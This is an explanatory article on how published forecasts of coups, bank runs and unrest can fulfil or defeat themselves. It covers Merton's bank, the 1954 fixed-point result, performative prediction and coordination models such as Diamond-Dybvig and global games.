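# How Published Forecasts of Political Crises Can Change the Crises They Predict

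## What it means for a forecast to change a political crisis

A forecast of a political crisis is an estimate, usually a probability, of whether a coup, a disputed election, mass unrest or a similar event will happen by a certain date. Research groups, government agencies and news organisations publish such estimates. So do prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and read the prices as probabilities. The readers of a forecast include people who will take part in the event or try to stop it, and their response to the forecast can make the crisis more or less likely than it would otherwise have been.

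Suppose a research group announces a 40% chance of a coup within the next month, and the figure leads the evening news. An army colonel who has long wanted the president gone, but assumed nobody else in the barracks would risk a coup, now has reason to think others might. A protest organiser must decide whether to call a march before any coup or keep people off the streets in case one happens. A shopkeeper who wonders what money in the bank will be worth after a coup joins the queue to withdraw it. The president sees the forecast too and replaces the commander of the palace guard. Within a week, these reactions could raise the chance of a coup well above 40% or reduce it to almost nothing, and publishing the forecast would have contributed to either change.

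A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Both definitions compare the event's probability with and without publication. Suppose a research group publishes a 40% chance of a coup, when the chance would have been 25% had it published nothing. If publication raises the chance to 35%, the forecast is self-fulfilling, even though a coup remains unlikely and 40% was too high. If the president responds with precautions that lower the chance to 10%, the forecast is self-defeating, even if a coup then succeeds. A low forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Publishing a 2% chance amounts to predicting that no coup will happen, and a colonel who believes it may well conclude that nobody would join an attempt.

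### Morgenstern's paradox and Merton's bank

The worry about self-defeating forecasts is about a century old. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book attacking business forecasting, then a young trade. He thought the economy was too complex for the regular patterns that forecasters at Harvard believed they could chart. He also raised a problem that better data could not solve, which was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in *Fortune Tellers*, Friedman's 2014 history of the early forecasters). Morgenstern compared the forecaster's position to Sherlock Holmes's pursuit of Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess the other's next move, knowing that the other is guessing too, so the guessing has no natural end. He thought adding more people made the problem worse.

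Morgenstern was right that people react to forecasts, but their reactions need not push the outcome away from the published figure. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that, under a fairly mild condition, some published forecast can still come true.

The best-known example of reactions that instead make a prediction come true is from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a fictional bank in 1932 that is flourishing and holds a large part of its assets in liquid form. One Wednesday, a rumour of insolvency brings two dozen factory workers to its counters. More anxious depositors join the queue, and by the end of Thursday the bank is ruined. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect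 its orbit. He also noted that the error is hard to dislodge because whoever spread the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

Merton required the belief behind a self-fulfilling prophecy to be false at the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must fail to see how their own belief produced the result. Neither condition suits a coup forecast very well. A 40% forecast for a single month is neither true nor false, and a colonel may understand that the coup depends on what colonels believe. Comparing the chance of a coup with and without publication avoids both problems.

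Real bank runs destroy solvent banks less often than the fame of Merton's story suggests. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American bank runs before federal deposit insurance and finds clear evidence that runs forced solvent banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but little evidence that runs often destroyed them. In the 1930s, and even in the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his story, the banks that failed already looked weaker than the banks that survived. Large depositors, who had better information, tended to keep their money in the solvent banks. If coups work in a similar way, a forecast would mostly endanger governments that were already fragile. The analogy is loose, though, because a president cannot suspend the government during a crisis as a bank can suspend withdrawals.

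### Private and public forecasts

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which cannot change events, from public forecasts, which can. Many political forecasts fall in between. An intelligence memo that only the president reads can stop a coup if the president acts on it, but it cannot embolden the colonel planning the coup, because he has never seen it.

Publishing a forecast can make it common knowledge as well as bringing it more readers. When the 40% figure leads the evening news, the colonel and the other officers all know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prediction markets get their social force this way. Many people may privately suspect that a leader is finished, but they cannot coordinate on private suspicions, and a single visible price gives them something to coordinate on. In work on social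 norms, Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) similarly conclude that people who want to conform to others, but are unsure what moves those others, give public information more weight than its content alone justifies. They do so because a public figure is evidence about what everyone else has just heard as well as about the country. A published 40% can therefore move an officer more than the same figure heard privately from a well-informed friend.

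### Four routes from forecast to event

First, people may learn something about the facts. The shopkeeper, who had no idea that the army was restless, now has some. This effect does not depend on anyone else reading the forecast. It can also produce large reactions to modest probabilities, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Biggs writes of bank runs that a depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses little, while one who leaves it in a failing bank may lose everything, so it is rational to withdraw before the truth is known. Similarly, when the forecast is 40%, moving savings abroad looks cheap. If enough people do it, the currency falls and the government is weaker than it was when the forecasters made their estimate.

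People may also learn from a forecast what others are likely to do. It may change the colonel's estimate of how many other officers would join a mutiny, even if it adds nothing to what the colonel knows about the army's grievances. That number matters more than almost anything else to someone contemplating mutiny. An article in Nautilus gives an example in which each person holds an opinion that is risky to voice and will speak only if enough others do. One additional speaker starts a cascade that raises the share speaking out from 10% to 100%. The example is constructed, so it shows that such a cascade is possible but not how often one happens.

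People who can prevent the event may take the forecast as a warning. The president might move suspect units away from the capital, pay overdue wages or open talks with the opposition, and foreign governments might threaten to cut off aid. This is the most obvious way for a forecast to defeat itself, and the makers of an early-warning system (a model or team that issues regular risk estimates for conflict, coups or unrest) usually hope for it. Preventive action can also backfire. Biggs describes a pattern he calls reactive conflict, in which one side expects an attack, strikes first and so provokes the attack it expected. In his example, police charge an unruly crowd that would have dispersed peacefully, and then have to fight it. A president who arrests a dozen officers because of a forecast may convince undecided officers that they will be arrested next.

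Finally, readers may come to see an act as normal or permitted. An officer who raised the subject of a coup at dinner before the broadcast would have marked himself as a plotter, but afterwards he can raise it as news. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested this kind of mechanism in 2018 with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They told participants one of two true facts about the 2016 presidential election, either that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area or that Hillary Clinton had won the county. They then offered a cash bonus to anyone who would authorise a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Half the participants believed that others from their area would see their decision.

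Among people who read that Clinton had won, fewer accepted the offer when they thought others would see it. Among people who read that Trump had won, that gap vanished because more of them accepted in public, while private decisions stayed the same. The information seems to have changed what people would do in front of others, but not their opinions. Bursztyn and colleagues connect this to the economist Timur Kuran's account of the late Soviet Union, where many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it. A credible public forecast of a regime's fall might correct such a belief quickly. But the experiment used an election result, which is a fact about what people had already done, and it measured a paid donation, whereas a mutineer risks prison or death. The finding applies best to the early stages of a coup, when officers are sounding each other out, and much less well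 to the decision to move tanks.

### Why the same forecast can push in opposite directions

When people respond to what they expect others to do, the direction of a forecast's effect depends on whether their choices are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Economists call choices complements when each person is more willing to act the more others are expected to act, and substitutes when each person is less willing. Driving on the left in Britain is an example of complements, since each driver keeps left because the others do and would switch sides in France. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example of traffic forecasts involves substitutes. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and fill it up, while a prediction of heavy traffic sends them elsewhere.

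A forecast that many people will act tends to fulfil itself when their actions are complements, because it draws more people in, and to defeat itself when they are substitutes, because it keeps people away. Mutiny looks like a clear case of complements, since a lone mutineer is in far more danger than one of five hundred. So does a bank run, because each withdrawal leaves the bank with less money to pay other depositors. Protest could be either, since a large crowd gives each marcher some protection, but a sympathiser who expects the square to be full anyway may decide to stay at home.

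A single coup forecast reaches all these groups at once. Nechepurenko writes the total response to a published probability *p* as

*B* = Σ ωᵢ βᵢ(*p*, σᵢ),

where βᵢ is the reaction of audience *i*, σᵢ is how sensitive that audience is to the forecast, and ωᵢ is how much the audience counts in bringing about the outcome. His audiences are elites, the media, voters and traders, and he argues that elites react far more strongly than voters. For a coup the weights would be more lopsided still, with a few hundred officers and the presidential guard counting for more than millions of depositors. The formula does not settle the sign of *B*. If the colonels react more strongly than the president, publication raises the chance of a coup, and if the president acts faster or more skilfully, it lowers it. Outsiders will seldom know which to expect.

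### Telling influence from foresight

Showing that a forecast changed an event is much harder than describing how it could. Suppose the published odds of a coup rise from 10% to 40% in a week, and the coup follows. Officers may have read the odds and been encouraged. It is also possible that the government had stopped paying the army, which angered soldiers and led forecasters to raise the odds, and that the coup would have happened without a published forecast. Biggs similarly distinguishes a belief that creates reality from one that only reflects it. The test is whether the outcome would have differed if people had believed something else. He notes that people involved in the events are poorly placed to judge, because beliefs that only reflect the facts are common and both kinds feel the same to the people who hold them.

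Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 US presidential race shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the events behind it. According to Nechepurenko, the odds of withdrawal on the prediction market Polymarket reportedly stood at about 19% before Biden's June debate with Trump, rose to 33% during it and reached roughly 50% by the following day. Biden withdrew in July. Donors and party leaders had seen the debate and could also see the odds, so the sequence of events alone cannot establish that the market caused their alarm, and Nechepurenko does not claim that it did.

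Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, state the difficulty exactly. The quantity a researcher wants is

E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(*Ŷ* = *ŷ*)],

the average outcome *Y* for cases with known facts *x* if someone were to set the forecast *Ŷ* by hand to the value *ŷ*. The "do" separates imposing a forecast from merely observing one. Now suppose that a forecaster always derives the same figure from the same facts. The records will then never contain two cases with identical facts and different forecasts, and in general no quantity of such records will reveal what the forecast did. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that some randomness in the forecasts removes the obstacle. Under further assumptions, so does a forecast that comes in steps, because the underlying facts shift smoothly from case to case while the published figure jumps.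 Their examples include a bank's predictions about its borrowers, where cases run into the thousands. Coups are rare, and forecasters may act on rumours that no researcher can later reconstruct.

Self-defeating forecasts pose an extra problem, because a warning that prevents a crisis looks like a mistake afterwards. Even when a forecast misses, the reason can be unclear. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and Leave won. Nechepurenko observes that such a miss may be ordinary error or may partly reflect complacency on the favoured side and alarm on the other, and that observational data cannot separate the two explanations.

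To show that a forecast changed an event, researchers need forecasts that varied for reasons unrelated to how likely the event was. In laboratory games, survey experiments and field experiments, they create that variation by drawing the forecast at random or choosing at random who sees it. In natural experiments, they look for an accident of timing or geography that changed what people heard without changing the facts. Biggs cautions that participants often suspect deception, so experiments may understate how strongly people respond to beliefs they sincerely hold. Experiments also cannot show how often misleading forecasts circulate in the real world. Giving military officers random estimates of a coup's likelihood would be unethical, which is why most of the strong evidence comes from voters, protesters and bank depositors.

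## The mathematics of forecasts that change their own outcome

After the colonel, the shopkeeper and the president react to a published coup forecast, the coup has some probability of happening. The response function, written *R*, gives that probability for each forecast that could be published. If publishing 40% leads to a 55% chance of a coup, then *R*(0.4) = 0.55. A forecast *p* is self-consistent if *R*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that publishing *p* leads to a coup with probability *p*.

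The 1954 answer to Morgenstern was that some published forecast can still come true. This requires only that *R* be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the true probability jump. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, had market prices in mind. Simon, in a separate paper, was thinking of election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind.

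### A line across a square

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a graph. The horizontal axis is the published probability *p*, and the vertical axis is the resulting probability *R*(*p*), both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so any forecast where the curve of *R* meets the diagonal is correct. The curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If *R* is continuous, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere. In algebra, *R*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1, so for a continuous *R* it must equal zero at some *p*.

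The proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Such a forecast is also less certain to exist than the drawing suggests. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy of traders facing uncertainty and found that even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

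### A forecast that leads to precautions

Suppose the chance of a coup is 40% if the forecasters stay silent, and that for every point they publish, the president takes precautions that lower it by half a point. Then

*R*(*p*) = 0.4 − 0.5*p*,

with a floor at zero. A private forecast of 40% would be correct, but publishing 40% brings the chance down to 20%. If the forecasters correct themselves and publish 20%, the president relaxes and the chance rises to 30%. Publishing 30% yields 25%, and publishing 25% yields 27.5%. Each correction halves the error and reverses its direction, so the figures close in on 26.7%, the solution of *p* = 0.4 − 0.5*p*. The 26.7% forecast is exactly right, and it is also self-defeating, because publishing it has removed a third of the original risk.

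Correction works here only because the president reacts mildly. Suppose the risk is 90% without a forecast and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers it by 1.5 points, so that *R*(*p*) = 0.9 − 1.5*p*, again with a floor at zero. The curve still crosses the diagonal, at 36%, so a correct forecast exists. But forecasters who start at 40% and keep publishing the probability their last forecast produced will move away from it, to 30%, 45%, 22.5%, 56% and 6%, and end up alternating between 0% and 90%.

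### A forecast that can choose between calm and crisis

Now suppose that the officers matter more than the president, and that

*R*(*p*) = 0.05 + 0.9(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, as happens when each officer will act only if enough others seem likely to.

| Published probability | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 5.9% | 5.9% |
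| 20% | 14.4% |
| 40% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 85.6% |
| 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 98% | 94.9% |

Three forecasts are self-consistent: 5.9%, 50% and 94.1%. The middle one is unstable because, near 50%, raising the published forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by 1.35 points, so small errors grow. Forecasters who publish 40% and keep correcting their forecast will move to 37%, 32% and 27%, and eventually reach 5.9%. If they start at 60%, the same corrections lead to 94.1%. Near 5.9% or 94.1%, raising the forecast by one point raises the true probability by only 0.3 points, so small errors shrink.

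The army's pay and grievances are the same in the 5.9% country and the 94.1% country. A forecaster who knew *R* could honestly publish either figure and be right, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. But the choice would decide whether the country stayed calm or almost certainly had a coup. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe Khosrowi's account of a dispute over what forecasters should do with this kind of influence. On the "appraisal" view, they may welcome it and use it for good, which here means publishing 5.9%. On the "mitigation" view, they should model people's reactions and cancel them out. Khosrowi accepts neither view, because forecasters who let their values pick the figure may lose credibility, while those who cancel every effect lose the benefits. In the S-shaped example, mitigation also leaves open which of the self-consistent forecasts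 to publish.

A forecaster's credibility also limits its influence. Suppose people expected a 5.9% chance of a coup, and they give a new forecast half the weight in forming their beliefs. If the forecast is 94.1%, they come to believe the chance is 50%, and the actual chance becomes 50%. The forecast greatly raises the risk but is still too high. Even publishing 100% would raise the chance only to about 54%, so no alarming forecast can be accurate. A research group with a modest reputation could therefore make a coup much more likely in a calm country, but not nearly certain.

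Palacio-Vera reaches a related conclusion with a model of "trackers", whose choices are strategic complements, and "hermits", whose choices are strategic substitutes. If everyone is a tracker, as in his example of a bank run, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not, provided people fully believe it, so the main obstacle is credibility. With enough hermits, as in a traffic jam, a public forecast can come true even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe it, because people learn from their mistaken expectations and adjust. Officers considering a coup have far fewer chances to learn this way than commuters do.

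### When the response jumps

The 1954 theorem fails if *R* jumps. Suppose the president arrests the plotters whenever the published probability exceeds 50% and otherwise does nothing. Arrests always stop the coup, and without arrests it always succeeds. Publishing a probability of 50% or less therefore makes the coup certain, and publishing a higher one makes it impossible. The curve runs along the top of the square to the middle, then jumps to the bottom without touching the diagonal, so every forecast is wrong.

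*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem with a forecast of Covid cases, where policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast is above one half. It proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each response. In the coup case, the forecaster would publish a 100% chance of a coup without arrests and a 0% chance with them. The president then orders the arrests, no coup follows, and the forecast is correct.

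This works because the forecast affects the outcome only through the arrests. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only when the conditions cut every path from the forecast to the event. A real coup forecast has many such paths. The colonel also reads "100% without arrests" and learns that other officers are ready, so the forecaster would have to condition on what the officers do as well, and then on what depositors and foreign governments do, which would leave little to forecast. Boeken and colleagues also mention the pandemic tactic of forecasting only a short time ahead, before new policies could take effect. This is less useful for coups, because a president can replace a commander overnight.

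Real responses may be less abrupt. If the president's threshold depends on mood and advice, the chance of arrests rises gradually with the published figure. *R* is then continuous, and a self-consistent forecast exists again. But the curve may still be so steep that repeatedly correcting the forecast makes it swing from one extreme to the other.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem with models that make thousands of forecasts at once. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper founded the field of performative prediction, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The model's parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns facts about an applicant into a forecast. The *distribution map*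 𝒟(θ) gives the distribution of facts and outcomes that results when the bank uses the model with parameters θ. For a single published coup forecast, θ is the probability *p*, and 𝒟(*p*) is the distribution in which a coup happens with probability *R*(*p*).

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues then separate two senses in which a model can be good. Write ℓ(*z*; θ) for the loss, the penalty for the model's error on a case *z*. A model is *performatively stable* if

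θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{*z* ~ 𝒟(θ_PS)} ℓ(*z*; θ),

which means that no other model would do better on the data this one has produced. It is *performatively optimal* if

θ_PO = arg min_θ E_{*z* ~ 𝒟(θ)} ℓ(*z*; θ),

which means that no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce. Stability is relatively easy to check, because the modeller needs only the data already in hand. Optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every alternative.

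For a coup forecast penalised by its squared error, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. The optimal forecast is usually something else. Its expected penalty is

*R*(*p*)(1 − *R*(*p*)) + (*R*(*p*) − *p*)²,

where *R*(1 − *R*) reflects the uncertainty of the event and (*R* − *p*)² the forecaster's miss. In the example with the cautious president, the self-consistent 26.7% carries an expected penalty of 0.196. Publishing 32.5% brings the chance of a coup down to 23.75%, so the forecast is almost nine points too high, yet the expected penalty falls to 0.189. The exaggeration pays because it makes coups rarer and therefore easier to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

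Exaggeration can also reduce a forecast's expected error when forecasts fulfil themselves. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To apply this to countries, suppose a fragile country would have a 70% chance of unrest if forecasts had no effect, and each percentage point above 50% in the forecast adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The stable forecast, which matches the risk it produces, is 72.2%. The optimal forecast is 75%, which produces a 72.5% risk.

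### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's loss into a part that depends on learning and a part that depends on steering. Suppose the present data come from a model φ, and a forecaster switches to θ. Writing Risk(θ, 𝒟) for the average loss of θ on data from 𝒟, the new loss is

Risk(θ, 𝒟(φ)) + [Risk(θ, 𝒟(θ)) − Risk(θ, 𝒟(φ))].

Learning means choosing a θ that fits the world as it is, which lowers the part outside the brackets. Steering means changing the world so that θ scores better, which lowers the part inside. When the forecaster facing the cautious president raises the forecast from 26.7% to 32.5%, the fit to existing conditions worsens by about 0.003, but the reaction to the new forecast improves the score by about 0.010, which outweighs the worse fit.

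Steering happens to prevent coups in that example, but it need not in the S-shaped one. A forecaster publishing 50% there has an expected penalty of 0.25, the highest a self-consistent forecast can have. Moving to either 5.9% or 94.1% reduces it to 0.056. Expected squared error is lower when the outcome is easier to predict, and the outcome is as easy to predict when a coup is nearly certain as when one is very unlikely.

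### When repeated retraining settles down

Modellers usually respond to changing data by retraining: they fit a new model to the latest outcomes, use it, and fit another when those outcomes change in turn. For a single forecast scored by squared error, this is the same as publishing whatever probability the last forecast produced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

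ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε measures how far the distribution of data moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured by earth mover's distance, the amount of probability that has to shift multiplied by how far it has to go. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change, and so how far a change in the data can move the fitted model. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. The sharper the rise, the less the fitted model moves when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero when that number is below 1.

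With one published probability and squared error, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of *R*, ignoring its sign. The condition therefore requires that each extra published point move the true probability by less than one point. The cautious president moves it by half a point, and the errors halved at every step. The overreacting president moves it by one and a half points, and the forecasts swung between extremes. The S-shaped curve also breaks the condition, because its slope reaches 1.35 in the middle. Retraining on that curve still settles from almost any starting point, but the final forecast depends on the starting point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex, however small ε is.

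Retraining can also make a model stop giving warnings that worked. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that use a model to identify patients likely to be readmitted and give them extra care. If the care works, the patients stay out of hospital, and the link between their medical histories and readmission disappears from the data. A coup model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it warns whenever soldiers go unpaid, and presidents respond by paying them. In the new data, reports of unpaid soldiers seldom precede coups. A modeller who retrains on those data without recording the warnings will conclude that unpaid wages are harmless, and the retrained model won't warn the next president who fails to pay soldiers.

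### Calibration without insight

Most results of this kind require a limit on how abruptly people react to forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves without this requirement that forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently. This holds even if *R* jumps and the forecasters do not know *R*, as long as they can keep publishing forecasts and observing what happens.

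His construction starts with an algorithm that tracks its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. Before each new forecast, it searches for the figure at which the weighted errors cancel. If forecasts near 30% have proved too low and forecasts near 40% too high, it publishes something in between. At that figure, neither outcome can keep adding to the old errors in the same direction, so the average error shrinks over time. This part works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After *n* rounds, the forecaster has *n* forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new case, which allows the method to work despite a jump.

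Perdomo's own example shows that such a forecast may be worth little. Let *R*(*p*) = *p* + 0.01 when *p* is at most 50% and *R*(*p*) = *p* − 0.01 when it is higher. No single forecast is self-consistent, because publication always moves the true probability by one point. A forecaster can instead publish 50% half the time and slightly above 50% the other half. The errors cancel, and any test that treats those two nearly identical figures alike will find the forecasts calibrated. But the event then has about a 50% chance every time, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. In this example, 50% is the forecast that leads to the greatest loss. Always publishing 0% or always publishing 100% would have been far more accurate, because the event would then have happened 1% or 99% of the time, respectively.

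So a forecaster can have a good calibration record even if the forecasts changed the outcomes. Perdomo observes that someone looking only at the data might conclude that such a forecaster was "just a great predictor". In a thousand countries like the one with the cautious president, a forecaster who published 26.7% for each would see about 267 coups and have an excellent record, though there would have been about 400 coups without the forecasts. In a thousand countries with the S-shaped response, a forecaster who published 94.1% would see about 941 coups and look just as good, though publishing 5.9% would have led to only about 59.

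### What carries over to coups

Coups are too rare for much of this mathematics to be useful. Perdomo's guarantee improves with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many. Keeping the average error within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 19,000 forecasts, even ignoring the part of his bound that depends on the algorithm. Monthly forecasts for every country would supply that many in eight or nine years. But in most countries the chance of a coup in a given month is well below 1%, so a margin of five points is useless. Narrowing it to half a point would take about 1.9 million forecasts, or more than eight centuries of monthly forecasts. The bound covers the worst case, and forecasters might need far fewer in practice, but they would still have to pool data from countries whose armies may react differently to forecasts.

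Nobody knows *R* for coups either. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and knew of no study that had built a distribution map by deploying one model after another in the real world and recording what happened. Researchers instead use invented distributions, or real data with an invented reaction added. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, for example, tested retraining on real credit records with simulated applicant reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that collecting a real map could be very expensive or even unethical, and would cover only the models someone had tried.

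Forecasters cannot safely rely on old records, because the forecasts published at the time may have affected the outcomes recorded. In a simple model, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the extra error from using such records grows with the square of the forecasts' influence and the square of the distance between the old forecasts and the new ones. If raising a published forecast by one point moves the true risk by half a point, and a new team publishes figures 20 points higher than its predecessor's, risk estimates based on the predecessor's records will be about 10 points off. Forecasters would be most likely to change their figures that much when a crisis was approaching.

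The basic theory also assumes that publishing the same forecast twice has the same effect both times, which a forecaster cannot check by rerunning events. After a warning, a president may purge the army, and the next warning will reach a different set of officers. If the first looked like a false alarm, fewer people will believe the second. Perdomo's theorem has the same problem because it lets forecasts change outcomes but not the facts on which later forecasts rest, and a purge changes both. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) cites Chadefaux's argument that adversaries who learn of a conflict forecast may adapt to it and make it wrong. Perdomo's algorithm can keep its average error low against such opponents over a long series of forecasts, but a single surprise can be enough for a plot to succeed.

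Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a "stateful" version of the theory, developed by Brown and colleagues, in which the next distribution of data depends on the present one as well as on the model in use. A stable state then consists of a model and a population that has finished adjusting to it. This version is closer to how armies and governments behave. But where people adjust slowly and the only data come from real use, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. A coup forecaster may have only a few days during a crisis, whereas a bank can wait several years for its customers to adjust to a new lending model.

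## Models of bank runs, uprisings and coups as problems of coordination

A response function summarises many separate decisions in one curve. Its shape depends on what each depositor, protester or officer stands to gain by acting, and on how much that gain depends on what others do. Economists have studied bank depositors' decisions most closely, using models that require little more than school algebra. Political scientists analyse revolutions and coups in much the same way.

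### How a sound bank can fail

In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) model how a run could destroy a healthy bank. Their bank puts deposits into long-term investments, which pay well if left alone but return only the original stake if the bank ends them early. Some depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who. By pooling deposits, the bank can offer those people more than they would get by investing alone and cashing in early. It pays for this by giving patient depositors a little less.

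Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example with 100 depositors who put in $1 each. Each dollar invested is worth $1 after one period and $2 after two. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and 25 people turn out to need the money. Paying them takes $32. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 depositors about $1.81 each. They could also withdraw early, but they wait because $1.81 is more than $1.28.

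Now suppose each of those 75 expects everyone else to withdraw. If the bank sells everything, it raises $100, enough to pay 78 people. Anyone who waits will get nothing, so all 100 rush to the bank. The investments are the same in both cases, and people's expectations prove correct each time. Economists call this a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching what the others do, so several outcomes can sustain themselves.

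Diamond and Dybvig thought almost any publicly observed event might start a bank run. Their examples include a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, "a negative government forecast" and sunspots, the economists' name for public signals that have no bearing on the facts but change behaviour because people expect others to react to them. Diamond adds that an inaccurate newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, since they might expect others to act on it. In June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning whether the American bank IndyMac was viable. Arifovic and Jiang (2014) recount in *Do Sunspots Matter?* that critics blamed the letter for the panic that followed among depositors, though the senator's doubts may have been justified.

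### Finding the tipping point

*Ten Isn't Large!* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler game in laboratory experiments. No player needs money early. Each has one unit in the bank and chooses whether to withdraw or wait, without seeing the others' choices. If everyone waits, each receives 2. A player who withdraws receives a smaller amount, *r*, as long as the bank has enough money.

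Suppose a share *f* of the players withdraw. For every unit deposited, the bank pays out *fr* and keeps 1 − *fr*, which doubles. The players who waited divide the proceeds, so each of them receives

2(1 − *fr*) / (1 − *f*).

Waiting and withdrawing pay the same when this equals *r*. Multiplying out gives 2 − 2*fr* = *r* − *fr*, and so

*f* = (2 − *r*) / *r*.

If withdrawing pays 1.54, the tipping share is 0.46/1.54, or about 30%. If it pays 1.33, the tipping share is 0.67/1.33, or about 50%. With ten players, the payoffs are:

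| Players withdrawing | Waiting pays (*r* = 1.54) | Withdrawing pays (*r* = 1.54) | Waiting pays (*r* = 1.33) | Withdrawing pays (*r* = 1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.54 | 1.84 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.56 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 10 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The same forecast can therefore start a run on one bank but not on another. If all the players believe that 40% will withdraw, everyone at the first bank withdraws and everyone at the second waits. The forecast is wrong in both cases, because identical players who believe the same forecast all make the same choice. If players differ in how much they believe the forecast or how much risk they will accept, the share who withdraw rises with the forecast along a smoother S-shaped curve.

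Without a forecast, players have to guess how many others will withdraw. At the first bank, a player who considers every share of withdrawals equally likely expects about 0.87 from waiting and 1.43 from withdrawing. At the second, the same player expects about 1.08 from waiting and 1.29 from withdrawing. Withdrawing is the safer choice at both banks, even though everyone would be better off if everyone waited. Arifovic and Jiang found that random forecasts influenced laboratory players mainly when the tipping share left them very unsure what others would do.

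### When private information leaves only one outcome

Diamond and Dybvig's model shows that a run is possible but gives no probability for it. The theory of global games can supply one. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied it to currency attacks in 1998, and Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner to bank runs in 2005. In a global game, people no longer know exactly how strong the bank or the government is, and each has a private estimate with a small error.

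Suppose that a coup succeeds if enough officers join, and that each officer has a private estimate of the share required. Officers join only if they think the chance of success is at least 60%. Those who think the government is about to collapse on its own will join whatever they expect of the others. Officers with slightly higher estimates of the share required know that many colleagues probably hold the lowest estimates and will join, so they join too. The same reasoning then applies to officers with the next higher estimate, and so on. A similar chain starts with officers who think that even a united army would fail, who stay out. The two chains meet at a single estimate, below which officers join and above which they stay out.

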